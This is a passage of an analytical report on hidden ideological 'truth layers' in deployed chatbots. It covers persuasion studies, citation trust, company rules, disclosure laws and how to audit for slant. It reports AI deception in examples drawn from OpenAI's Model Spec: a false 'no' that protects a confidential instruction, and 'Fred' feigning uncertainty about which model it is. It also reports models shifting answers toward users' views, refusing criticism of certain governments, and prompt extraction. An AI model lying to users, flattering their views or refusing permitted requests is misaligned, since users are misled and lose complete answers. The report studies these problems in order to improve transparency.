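People are less likely to notice slant when they agree with it. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, participants rated chatbots on a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher scores meant a bias towards the user's own opinion. They gave the agreeable chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that could have been chance. They did notice the slant of the chatbot that disagreed with them, and gave it 2.64. A party's supporters may therefore be the least likely to complain about its chatbot. In pilot tests, however, users soon lost interest in a very strongly slanted version, which gave opinions instead of answering questions.

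A deployer can also make a slant less noticeable. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used AI to edit headlines from a liberal outlet and asked conservatives to judge them. Swapping words for synonyms made no detectable difference, but when the AI changed how the headlines presented the issue, conservatives found them less biased and more trustworthy. The researchers wanted to make news acceptable across party lines, but a deployer could use the same technique to make a partisan source look impartial.

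Noticing the slant may not protect readers much. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, participants who recognised the bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. Neither comparison was randomized, so their knowledge of AI may not be the reason.

### Links that readers seldom check

Links can raise trust in an answer whether or not they support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 Americans search answers on nine subjects, including gun control and inflation. Links made people trust AI answers more and made them more willing to share them. Broken and invented links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It was significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration or climate change.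 Readers may rely less on links when they already have a firm opinion.

Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Participants rated answers with one citation as highly as answers with five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but they checked citations in fewer than 10 percent of the answers that had any, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its address. When they did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations.

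Evidence from platforms where people compare AI answers is mixed on whether they favour citations that support the text. *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones did, with effects of 0.27 and 0.29 in its statistical model. Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect. But on *SciArena* (2025), where the questions concern scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised mismatches between an answer's citations and its reference list, and that they preferred fewer but more diverse citations. People probably check sources more carefully when the task is about research.

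Even careful checking wouldn't expose the ministry's layer, because its links are genuine. The pupil is misled by assuming that nothing is missing from the answer. Li and Aral asked about something close to this, whether each answer seemed complete. But their main results combine that rating with four others, including accuracy and trustworthiness, so they don't show how links affect the belief that an answer is complete.

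It is also unclear whether people trust an answer more because it comes from AI. Li and Aral found that, on average, people trusted the same information less in an AI answer than in ordinary search results. But Stanford (2025) summarised research in which people were more open to opposing political arguments when these were attributed to AI, because they thought AI was more objective.

### What warnings do

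A short warning can greatly reduce a chatbot's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on housing. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

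The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 percent. Without it, participants' answers moved by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale, so the warning reduced the shift by a few points. General trust in AI didn't fall significantly. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave them no significant extra protection.

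DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a vague warning about bias did not make GPT-4.1 less persuasive. The model talked to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. One group first read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to correct this. Its members changed their minds about as much as people who had read nothing.

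Other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. This warning reduced the change in beliefs by 23 percent. A stronger warning, which added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, reduced it by 28 percent. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34 percent without a warning to 22 percent with the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, rather than simply ignoring it.

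The two general warnings may have worked differently because they described different problems. DiGiuseppe and Robison's presented bias as a flaw that developers were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's said that someone might have instructed the chatbot to manipulate readers. Nobody has compared the two texts directly, and the experiments differed in their subjects. But if motive explains the difference, "This model can make mistakes" is a poor label for a chatbot with a political truth layer.

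Warnings can also keep people from accepting accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told the chatbot to be truthful, so their partisan warnings mostly blocked the correction of mistakes. The stronger warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally. A politician who dislikes accurate answers could get the same result by calling the chatbot biased, whether or not it is.

A warning on the ministry's chatbot would have to direct pupils to other sources, because doubting its true statements would not help them. Both experiments measured opinions after a conversation, not whether people looked for missing facts. Neither tested a label that names the deployer and lists the permitted sources.

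Explaining the technology is unlikely to be enough. Li and Aral showed some people Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses, and found no effect on trust on average. Among people who had never used generative AI, the explanation raised trust. It described the system's "high quality web results", so it was partly an advertisement. A deployer's account of its own truth layer might be too.

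### What users want to know

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the hidden instructions given to chatbots. About 68 percent definitely wanted some transparency about these instructions, and another 21 percent wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot handles sensitive data or gives legal or medical advice. When participants divided 100 points among possible risks, biased worldviews received the most. One participant worried that a company's prompt could give "a false impression to the user that the answers are objective and unbiased".

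The sample was small and fairly well informed. About 44 percent used AI at least daily, and only 12 percent had been completely unaware that system prompts exist. The general public may care less, or may care more after learning about them.

Participants disagreed about what form disclosure should take. The complete prompt was the most popular option, at 27 percent, followed by a summary at 23 percent. About 60 percent wanted the information when they first used a chatbot, and 55 percent wanted it after updates. A notice at first use would come before the first answer, like the warnings that worked in experiments. With update notices, Grok's users could have learned when xAI changed the chatbot's political instructions.

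Most respondents still wanted transparency, although about 73 percent accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks and 40 percent thought political groups might exploit them. Neumann and colleagues didn't ask about publishing lists of permitted sources, which would be more useful than publishing the prompt for a product like Truth Search AI.

People who want to see a prompt may not read it. If people rarely hover over a citation, few will read several pages of instructions in a settings menu.

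About 79 percent of users also wanted some influence over the system prompt, mostly through preferences or ready-made options, and only 8 percent wanted to edit it freely. Some feared that their changes would make the answers worse. A menu of perspectives would suit many of these users.

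## What companies and laws say users must be told

Most of the people Neumann and colleagues surveyed wanted to know something about a chatbot's hidden instructions. OpenAI has made one of the most specific promises to tell users about them, but the promise covers only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Other developers' rules, and US and EU laws, mostly concern other things, such as whether users know they are talking to a machine.

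### OpenAI's promise on localization

In its February 2026 statement on localization, OpenAI allows changes to an answer's language or tone but not to the substance or balance of its facts. If OpenAI leaves something out because a local law requires it, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises that the answer will identify anything OpenAI adds.

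Suppose the country in the Port Ansel example passed a law against publishing the union's burial register. A localized ChatGPT could report the inquiry's count of 31 dead and add that national law prevents it from giving a second casualty figure. The pupil still wouldn't learn that the register lists 58 people, but would know that another figure exists and could ask a teacher about it.

The law could still make the answer one-sided. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, bars localization from overriding the Spec's more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). A government that wanted its own account of 1921 could therefore try to get it by passing a law, and users would have only the notice to protect them.

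The Spec's rule against avoiding sensitive topics is also weaker than its rule on objectivity. In the 2025 edition it is a "guideline", the lowest of five levels and the only one that localization may override without a legal reason. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about Tiananmen Square. Refusing to answer violates the rule, and so does a cheerful answer about the square's cultural importance. A localized version that declined to discuss Port Ansel might not break this rule, but it could break another that forbids the model from steering users by refusing to engage with controversial topics.

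Some omissions are easier to mark than others. When a filter deletes a sentence, the software has a record of the deletion and can insert a notice. But if post-training has taught a model never to mention the burial register, no draft contains the figure, so nothing triggers a notice. OpenAI was reportedly using post-training for the UAE's version. It could train the model to add the notice too, but users would then depend on the model to produce it every time.

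### What binds OpenAI's customers

OpenAI's "red-line principles" apply to every use of its models, including national versions. They rule out persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". A chatbot that gave voters the wrong polling date would clearly break them. The principles don't define manipulation, so it is much less clear whether a chatbot that gave only the government's account of a massacre would break them too.

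OpenAI's promises about balance and notices don't extend as far. It encourages, but doesn't require, companies that build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its transparency principles. The promises may not cover even the Estonian school app, because ChatGPT Edu is a subscription for organisations. The Estonian ministry may well want balanced answers, but pupils seem to be relying more on its intentions than on OpenAI's promise.

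OpenAI says it leaves customers this freedom because it expects deployers who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors, and because anyone can get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own products. Both reasons assume that people can switch chatbots and know when they should. A pupil whose school blocks other chatbots can't switch, and a shopper who could leave a store's chatbot has no reason to if the slant is invisible.

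OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that determines which ones the model follows when they conflict. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by the deployer's, the user's and finally the guidelines. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a deployer, who ranks above the user, can switch it off.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the correct response is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model instead says it has no opinion and offers several perspectives. OpenAI acknowledges in a note that the user may not know of the deployer's instruction, and that it generally gives deployers "broad latitude" of this kind. It adds that some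 forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and can lead to action against the deployer's account.

Another rule forbids the model to steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. That is close to a definition of informational bias. But the rule concerns the model's own agenda, whereas the ministry's agenda comes to the model as an instruction it should normally follow.

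OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, which keeps any change "transparent and legible". This is true when a user asks for one side of an argument, but not when the deployer writes the instruction, because then only the deployer can read it.

OpenAI is stricter about its own products. It promises never to use system messages, its own standing instructions, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The 2025 Spec also tells the model not to let outside customisation of ChatGPT introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The dockworkers' union could therefore face a stricter rule for its history guide as a custom GPT, an add-on inside ChatGPT, than for the same guide on its own website.

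These limits seem to have survived the Spec's latest revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026, which groups its rules under five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the five is honesty and transparency, and that most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found no change in the red-line principles and no fundamental change in the chain of command.

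### When a user asks about the instructions

A user can ask a chatbot whether someone told it what to say, but under the 2025 Spec, the deployer can influence the reply. In one example, a company doesn't want users to know that its chatbot, Fred, is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the correct reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI comments that the model should comply with such requests from deployers "without trying to police the truth", though a deployer who uses the output to mislead people may be breaking the usage policies.

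OpenAI says its model should never lie to protect an instruction that it merely assumes is confidential. If someone has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential, OpenAI prefers that the model refuse to answer, but would rather it lie than reveal the instruction. In OpenAI's example, the model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". After some probing, the user demands a yes or no on whether the model has recently seen part of the instruction, and OpenAI considers a false "no" the correct answer. It expects such exchanges to be very rare and to come mostly from people trying to extract secrets.

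A pupil who had read about hidden prompts might ask the same kind of question for a better reason. If the ministry marked its line about the Port Ansel "riot" as confidential, the pupil would probably get a refusal at first and might get a denial if they kept asking.

Even an honest model could reveal only part of a truth layer. The source list, ranking and output filter can all operate outside the model, which may then have no information about them. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product.

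The deployer may not know all the instructions either. OpenAI can add system messages to a customer's requests, and the 2025 Spec's definitions say customers may not know what these messages contain or even that they exist. The union could therefore publish its entire prompt in good faith and still leave out some of the instructions behind an answer.

### Anthropic, xAI, Google and Perplexity

Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to train Claude, gives deployers similar freedom but sets a higher standard of honesty. Under the January 2026 edition, a deployer can give Claude another name, limit it to certain subjects or have it keep the system prompt confidential. Claude may decline to reveal the prompt but shouldn't deny having one. It may decline to say which model a product uses, but it shouldn't deny being Claude, so Fred's "not sure" would be hard to justify. If a deployer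 rules out a subject, Claude should still tell users it can't help with it, so they can look elsewhere.

Under the constitution, Claude also counts as deceptive if it intentionally creates a false impression through true statements or selective framing. This seems to rule out the ministry's answer. The constitution makes an exception for answers within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. A catechism tutor that shows the parish's name beside each answer fits the exception, but a "History Helper" with no named sponsor doesn't. However, if the ministry's source list keeps the burial register out of the search results, Claude could give a one-sided answer without intending to mislead.

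Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. An outsider can more easily check whether a model followed a specific rule than whether it showed good judgement, so good judgement, the higher standard, may be harder to enforce.

Anthropic's usage policy requires deployers to tell users of a public chatbot that it is an AI, and prohibits them from using Claude for election misinformation or covert influence campaigns. It doesn't require them to publish their prompts or source lists.

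xAI has published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub since May 2025. The site keeps old versions of each file, so anyone can see when a line appeared or vanished, which makes tests like the New York Times's much easier to run. Anthropic also publishes the main system prompts for its own Claude apps. Both companies do this voluntarily, and neither publishes the prompts of businesses that build on its models. Nor can anyone outside confirm that a published file is the one in use, though a tester can check whether the model's behaviour fits it.

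Google's terms for its search tool don require deployers to tell users about a truth layer, but they do give users a way around it. When an answer comes with search suggestions, the deployer must display them. Google presumably wants the traffic, but a user who taps a suggestion also reaches an ordinary Google results page, where the deployer's list of excluded sites should have no effect.

A supplier that has never seen a customer's list cannot check whether the customer has disclosed it, whatever the supplier's terms require. Perplexity was in this position with Truth Social.

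### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Brookings explains that it limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", but defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A vendor might reasonably worry that an accurate summary of research on unconscious bias would fail the neutrality requirement.

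The order's disclosure rule is easier to defend than its list of concepts. It bars vendors from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find out about them. A perspective that the user chose from a menu would be allowed, and so would one that was clearly labeled. Read literally, the rule covers both conservative and liberal hidden slants.

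The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report objectionable answers. Agencies can also ask for information about system prompts, post-training, bias tests and changes made by companies other than the original developer, such as resellers who configure someone else's model.

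The order is probably the closest American rules come to a disclosure duty for truth layers, but the information goes to the agency that buys the product. The order does not cover chatbots that parties and companies offer to the public. The agency also judges whether the vendor has complied, and a vendor that loses its contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for the system's removal. A company unsure how officials will react to an answer has an incentive to adjust it to suit them.

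Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative in response to the political change in Washington. Its researchers tested the public versions, so the finding doesn't cover the versions vendors supply to federal agencies.

### European rules and laws against deception

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Both Port Ansel chatbots could meet this requirement with the line "You are chatting with an AI", without naming the sponsor, the sources or the perspective. The Act also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The label discloses only that a machine wrote the text, and publishers don't need it if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial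 responsibility.

Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. A company that modifies such a model has this duty only if the modification is large. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on the ministry's few thousand questions and answers would use far less.

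The EU AI Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and human oversight, start in December 2027. Most of the documentation will go to deployers and regulators, so voters may not see it. A party could also argue that its chatbot isn't high-risk because it only informs people about its policies.

California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, covers smaller changes. It requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of the data they used, and counts a company as a developer if its fine-tuning materially changes how a system works. Such a summary might reveal that a campaign group had trained a chatbot on its own pamphlets. It wouldn't reveal a prompt or a source list, and no law in force in the EU or the United States appears to require a deployer to publish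 either.

Laws against deceptive business practices could require companies to disclose some ideological tailoring. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A regulator could call Trump Media's failure to disclose Truth Search AI's apparent source filter a material omission. The company could reply that users wouldn't expect a neutral search on Donald Trump's social network, and that the tool showed them its links.

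These laws mostly apply to commerce, so they would rarely cover a ministry's free history chatbot or a party's campaign tool. Officials can also use them to punish answers they dislike. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a deceptive-practices claim because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. By contrast, a rule requiring deployers to disclose their sources would apply regardless of the opinions in the answers.

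American deployers may have a constitutional right to choose their sources. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as protected expression, and a deployer could argue that its list of permitted sites is protected too. A law requiring deployers to disclose the list would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to change it.

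The table compares OpenAI's promises with what its customers, federal vendors and companies under the EU's AI Act must disclose.

| Part of the layer | OpenAI, to users of consumer ChatGPT | Customer building on OpenAI's models, to its users | Vendor, to a US agency | Company under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | links, but no promise to publish a list | links to web results, but no list | if the agency asks about the product's configuration | no specific duty |
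| System prompt | promises openness about significant changes | not required | if the agency asks | no specific duty |
| Perspective setting | promises openness about significant changes | not required | ideological judgments must be readily accessible to the user | no specific duty |
| Fine-tuning | promises openness about significant changes | not required by OpenAI; California may require a data summary | if the agency asks | public summary of training content, for large modifications only |
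| Omitted content | promises a notice in each answer when a law requires the omission | not required | no specific duty | no specific duty |

### The case for secrecy

Deployers have some good reasons to keep parts of a layer private. Someone who knows which words trigger a filter can avoid them, and an attacker with the full prompt can keep rephrasing a request until the model ignores the prompt's instructions. A public list of permitted sites shows marketers and propagandists where to plant material. A competitor could also quickly copy a prompt that took months to refine.

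xAI's record shows that a company can be open about one part of a system and protective of another. Although it publishes Grok's prompts, it sued in December 2025 to block California's training-data law, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. OpenAI hides most of its models' step-by-step reasoning, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the reasoning may contain unsuitable content. That has a cost for users, since it was Grok 4's visible reasoning that allowed Willison to catch it searching for Musk's opinion.

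The security argument applies to only part of a truth layer. A list of blocked words can help an attacker, but the ministry's instruction to write "riot" doesn't protect the chatbot. The ministry could publish its approved statements and perspective while withholding the filter's keywords. The risk of planted material also depends on which sources are listed, because outsiders can add posts to an open forum much more easily than documents to a national archive.

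The trade-secret argument is stronger for a company's pricing rules or customer-service scripts than for political instructions. A political party presumably wants people to know its chatbot's stance on immigration, and it loses little if a rival copies that stance. If an instruction is valuable only while users don't know about it, that is a reason to disclose it.

Companies can't rely on keeping a system prompt secret. Users got Gab's chatbot Arya to print its prompt. A deployer that publishes an accurate summary of its prompt can explain its choices before someone else finds them. If publishing the full configuration would do real damage, an independent auditor could inspect it in confidence.

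### Whether anyone has tested the promises

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Spec, but the test can't show whether users learn about a hidden layer. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to cover 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant responses |
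|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause, so it gives only a rough picture of any one rule. The prompts describe everyday situations and aren't designed to trick the model. One OpenAI model graded the others, but this is less worrying because the researchers checked the scoring rubrics against human judgments.

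For hidden tailoring, the larger problem is that the tests count obeying the deployer as compliance. In one test, a deployer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it writes one. By the same logic, a model that obeyed an instruction to argue against affirmative action would pass, whether or not the user knew about the instruction. A model can therefore score high while giving a slanted answer that the user takes for a neutral one.

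OpenAI's work on political bias is closer to the subject but harder to check. In July 2025, after feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, OpenAI announced that it was developing tests based on how people use ChatGPT. Brookings agrees that the usual political quizzes are a poor substitute for everyday questions, but it criticises OpenAI for giving little detail about how it developed its 500 prompts and no way to reproduce the results. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's evaluation and calls for a shared standard that outsiders could use.

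The rules also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before the October rewrite. OpenAI keeps dated editions online, so critics can compare them as Mowshowitz did. It aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits the models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition. If a model gives an unbalanced answer, OpenAI can fairly say that it hasn't yet finished training its models to follow the Spec.

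That excuse doesn't cover promises about OpenAI's own conduct, such as its promise never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. But outsiders can't check that promise without seeing the messages. The promise to mark omissions should be easier to test, because anyone who knew what the law required OpenAI to leave out could see that a notice was missing. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would need a localized version and a legally restricted subject, and the only pilot OpenAI names is the school app in Estonia, where the law restricts relatively little.

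## Detecting a hidden layer from outside

Most deployers have not promised any notices, so an outsider who suspects a truth layer can usually examine only the answers. The usual method is a paired audit, which puts the same questions to two versions of a system and compares their answers and sources. A careful audit can show that the versions differ and by how much. Finding out who caused the difference is harder, and may be impossible without the company's help.

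### Running a paired audit

Suppose a teacher suspects that the ministry's history chatbot slants its answers about Port Ansel. The teacher could compare them with answers from the same underlying model without the ministry's settings, using the developer's API, if the ministry has said which model it uses. This is a better test than comparing the ministry's chatbot with the union's, because if those two disagree, either could be the slanted one.

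The teacher then writes the questions in neutral words, because a loaded term can change an answer by itself. Some questions should be about subjects the ministry has no reason to slant, such as photosynthesis. If the two versions differ as much on photosynthesis as on the strike, the cause is probably something general, like a preference for short answers. Changing one element at a time helps to find what triggers a difference. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) did this in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, which tested how Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini handled election questions in ten languages. They swapped "EU election" for "US election" and left the rest of the prompt alone.

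Earlier messages can influence a chatbot's answers, so each question needs a new conversation. Stanusch and colleagues advise using a clean browser and a private window, and staying logged out if the chatbot allows it. They also used software to send prompts many times with the same browser settings and a Dutch internet address. Both versions should get each question at about the same time, since the web, the model or the settings may change overnight. *Location, Location, Generation* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini answer differently depending on where the user is. It measured changes over time by repeating its questions from the same connection three days later.

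A service can learn a user's location from a setting or from the user's internet address, and the same study tested these separately. It first collected 24,000 answers from ChatGPT over one network, with some requests naming a city as the user's location. It then collected 7,200 answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, without a stated location, over connections in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Location may not affect the answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) ran 528 searches about pregnancy and baby care from five American cities and found no significant differences in Google's AI summaries. Political questions asked from different countries could give a different result.

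Auditors need to test the effect of language separately from that of country, because people in different countries usually ask in different languages. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) made the same 120 searches in English in eleven countries and repeated them in the main local language in four. In China it searched only in Chinese, so its Chinese results can't separate the effect of language from that of country. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) likewise treats its results as differences between whole settings and doesn't attribute them to the language or the search company. It found that answers with much the same meaning could appear beside very different sets of websites, so an auditor has to score sources and text separately.

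A scorer who knows which answers came from the ministry may see slant that isn't there. The teacher should therefore remove names and links, shuffle the answers and have at least two people score them independently.

| What to score | Method | Example from Port Ansel |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | sort the links by owner, apart from the text | share of links that lead to ministry sites |
| Omissions | check each answer against a list of facts written beforehand | the wage cut; the 58 names in the burial register |
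| Framing | record contested words and who is described as acting | "riot" or "massacre" |
| Refusals | count answers that decline or dodge the question | "I can only help with the curriculum" |

The list of facts has to draw on sources from both sides. If the answers are in several languages, the scorers should see them translated into a single language.

### How many answers are enough

A few questions can expose a crude source filter. When Axios tested Truth Search AI, Fox News was the leading source in all seven answers. If a neutral system would rank Fox News first a fifth of the time, and each answer were independent of the others, the probability of seven out of seven would be:

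0.2⁷ = 0.0000128, or about 1 in 78,000

This is the chance that a neutral system would produce such a run, not the chance that Truth Search AI is neutral. It also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If a neutral system would rank Fox News first half the time, the figure is 1 in 128. If five outlets would each come first a fifth of the time, and the testers would have been equally suspicious of a run by any of them, the chance that one of them comes first all seven times is about 1 in 16,000. Similar questions may also lead to the same outlet for ordinary reasons, which is why the question about a film review was useful.

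Small differences in wording take much more work to establish. Suppose the reference version writes "riot" in 50 percent of its answers and the ministry's version does so in 60 percent. The teacher accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this one. The number of answers needed from each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 384

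The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the teacher needs about 390 answers from each version, or 780 in all. The required number grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Rate in the reference version | Rate in the suspected version | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
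| 50% | 80% | about 40 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

The calculation assumes that answers are independent, but ten replies to the same question are usually alike. If a chatbot nearly always answers a given question the same way, asking 39 questions ten times each gives the teacher little more than 39 observations. New questions therefore add more than repeats, although the teacher needs some repeats to see how much the answers vary by chance. Comparing the versions question by question also helps, because it removes the variation between easy and contentious questions.

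A teacher who tests twenty words at the 5 percent level should expect one false alarm even if the two versions are identical. Publishing the choice of main comparison before collecting answers prevents the teacher from picking a favourite result afterwards.

### Similar slants without a deployer's layer

Even a large, well-measured slant may have nothing to do with a deployer. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to criticise governments. Its seven requests included writing a protest flyer, writing a satirical limerick and giving yes-or-no opinions. Each request covered four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, five of which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The Board ran each request five times and, after a few technical failures, had 13,524 responses.

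The models refused 34 percent of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive places, compared with 14 percent for the permissive ones. All the requests came from an Australian internet address. The Board had switched off the cloud companies' optional filters, and its only standing instruction was to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly. Nobody had configured these models for the Thai government, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Thailand's king and fulfilled all five for a flyer criticising Charles III.

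The gap varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of the requests about restrictive places and 16 percent of the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the first group and none of the second, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either. Speech laws don't fully explain the pattern, because Claude Sonnet 4 also refused nearly half of the requests about Taiwan, where speech is well protected. The report is inconsistent about some other models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests according to the text, but the table on Taiwan shows a 25 percent refusal rate. The overall gap is therefore more reliable than those models' individual scores.

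The models declined 41 percent of opinion requests for each group of places, so an audit that asked only for opinions would have missed the gap in refusals. To check the software's labels, two reviewers both judged the same 390 responses without seeing each other's verdicts or the software's. They agreed almost perfectly, and the software matched their consensus 97 percent of the time.

The Board could not determine the cause, but it lists training data, the companies' efforts to shape model behaviour and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. The models' own explanations didn't help, because several said they never criticise named world leaders and then criticised Trump. A pupil who asks a chatbot why it left something out may get an equally confident and unreliable answer.

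Waight, Yang and colleagues found evidence for one of those causes in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. They compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of a large open collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents in that part, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the state news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because others had copied the text across the web. A developer that excluded state media sites from its training data would therefore still include most of the matching documents.

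The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a small model with public weights, on scripted news to see how such text affects a model. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

They then looked for the same pattern in a commercial model by asking GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read the answers in unlabelled pairs, with both answers shown in the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. For control questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, so the answers to Chinese-language questions weren't simply more positive about everything. The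 teacher's questions about photosynthesis are meant to serve as the same kind of control.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, Waight and colleagues found that where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when answering in that language than in English. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't compare a commercial model with a version trained without state-controlled media. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that they found no evidence that governments had intended to influence chatbots. A chatbot can therefore acquire a pro-government slant without anyone intending it. A teacher who questioned the ministry's chatbot in the national language and the reference model in English could easily blame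 the ministry for such a slant.

Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 conversations with six systems on five topics, from abortion to pineapple on pizza. The scripted users differed only in their randomly assigned views, which they revealed in small talk. They then asked the main question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

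| System | Response to users who asked about abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | answered and moved towards each user's view |
| Google's Gemma 4 | refused everyone |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | moved towards conservative users only |

An average score would hide most of this. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that always gives a balanced answer, one that always refuses and one that tells each side what it wants to hear could all average 5. Timoneda therefore recorded refusals as a separate outcome. This also helped in comparing two releases. On abortion, Grok 3 had moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives.

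If the teacher uses only fresh accounts and gives no personal details, the audit will miss a chatbot that changes its answer after a pupil mentions that their father is a docker. But if only one of the two versions sees such a remark, the audit may find a slant that comes from the user. Timoneda tested the commercial models through their APIs, so the results may not match the consumer apps. They still show that models can treat users differently even when no church or party has configured them to.

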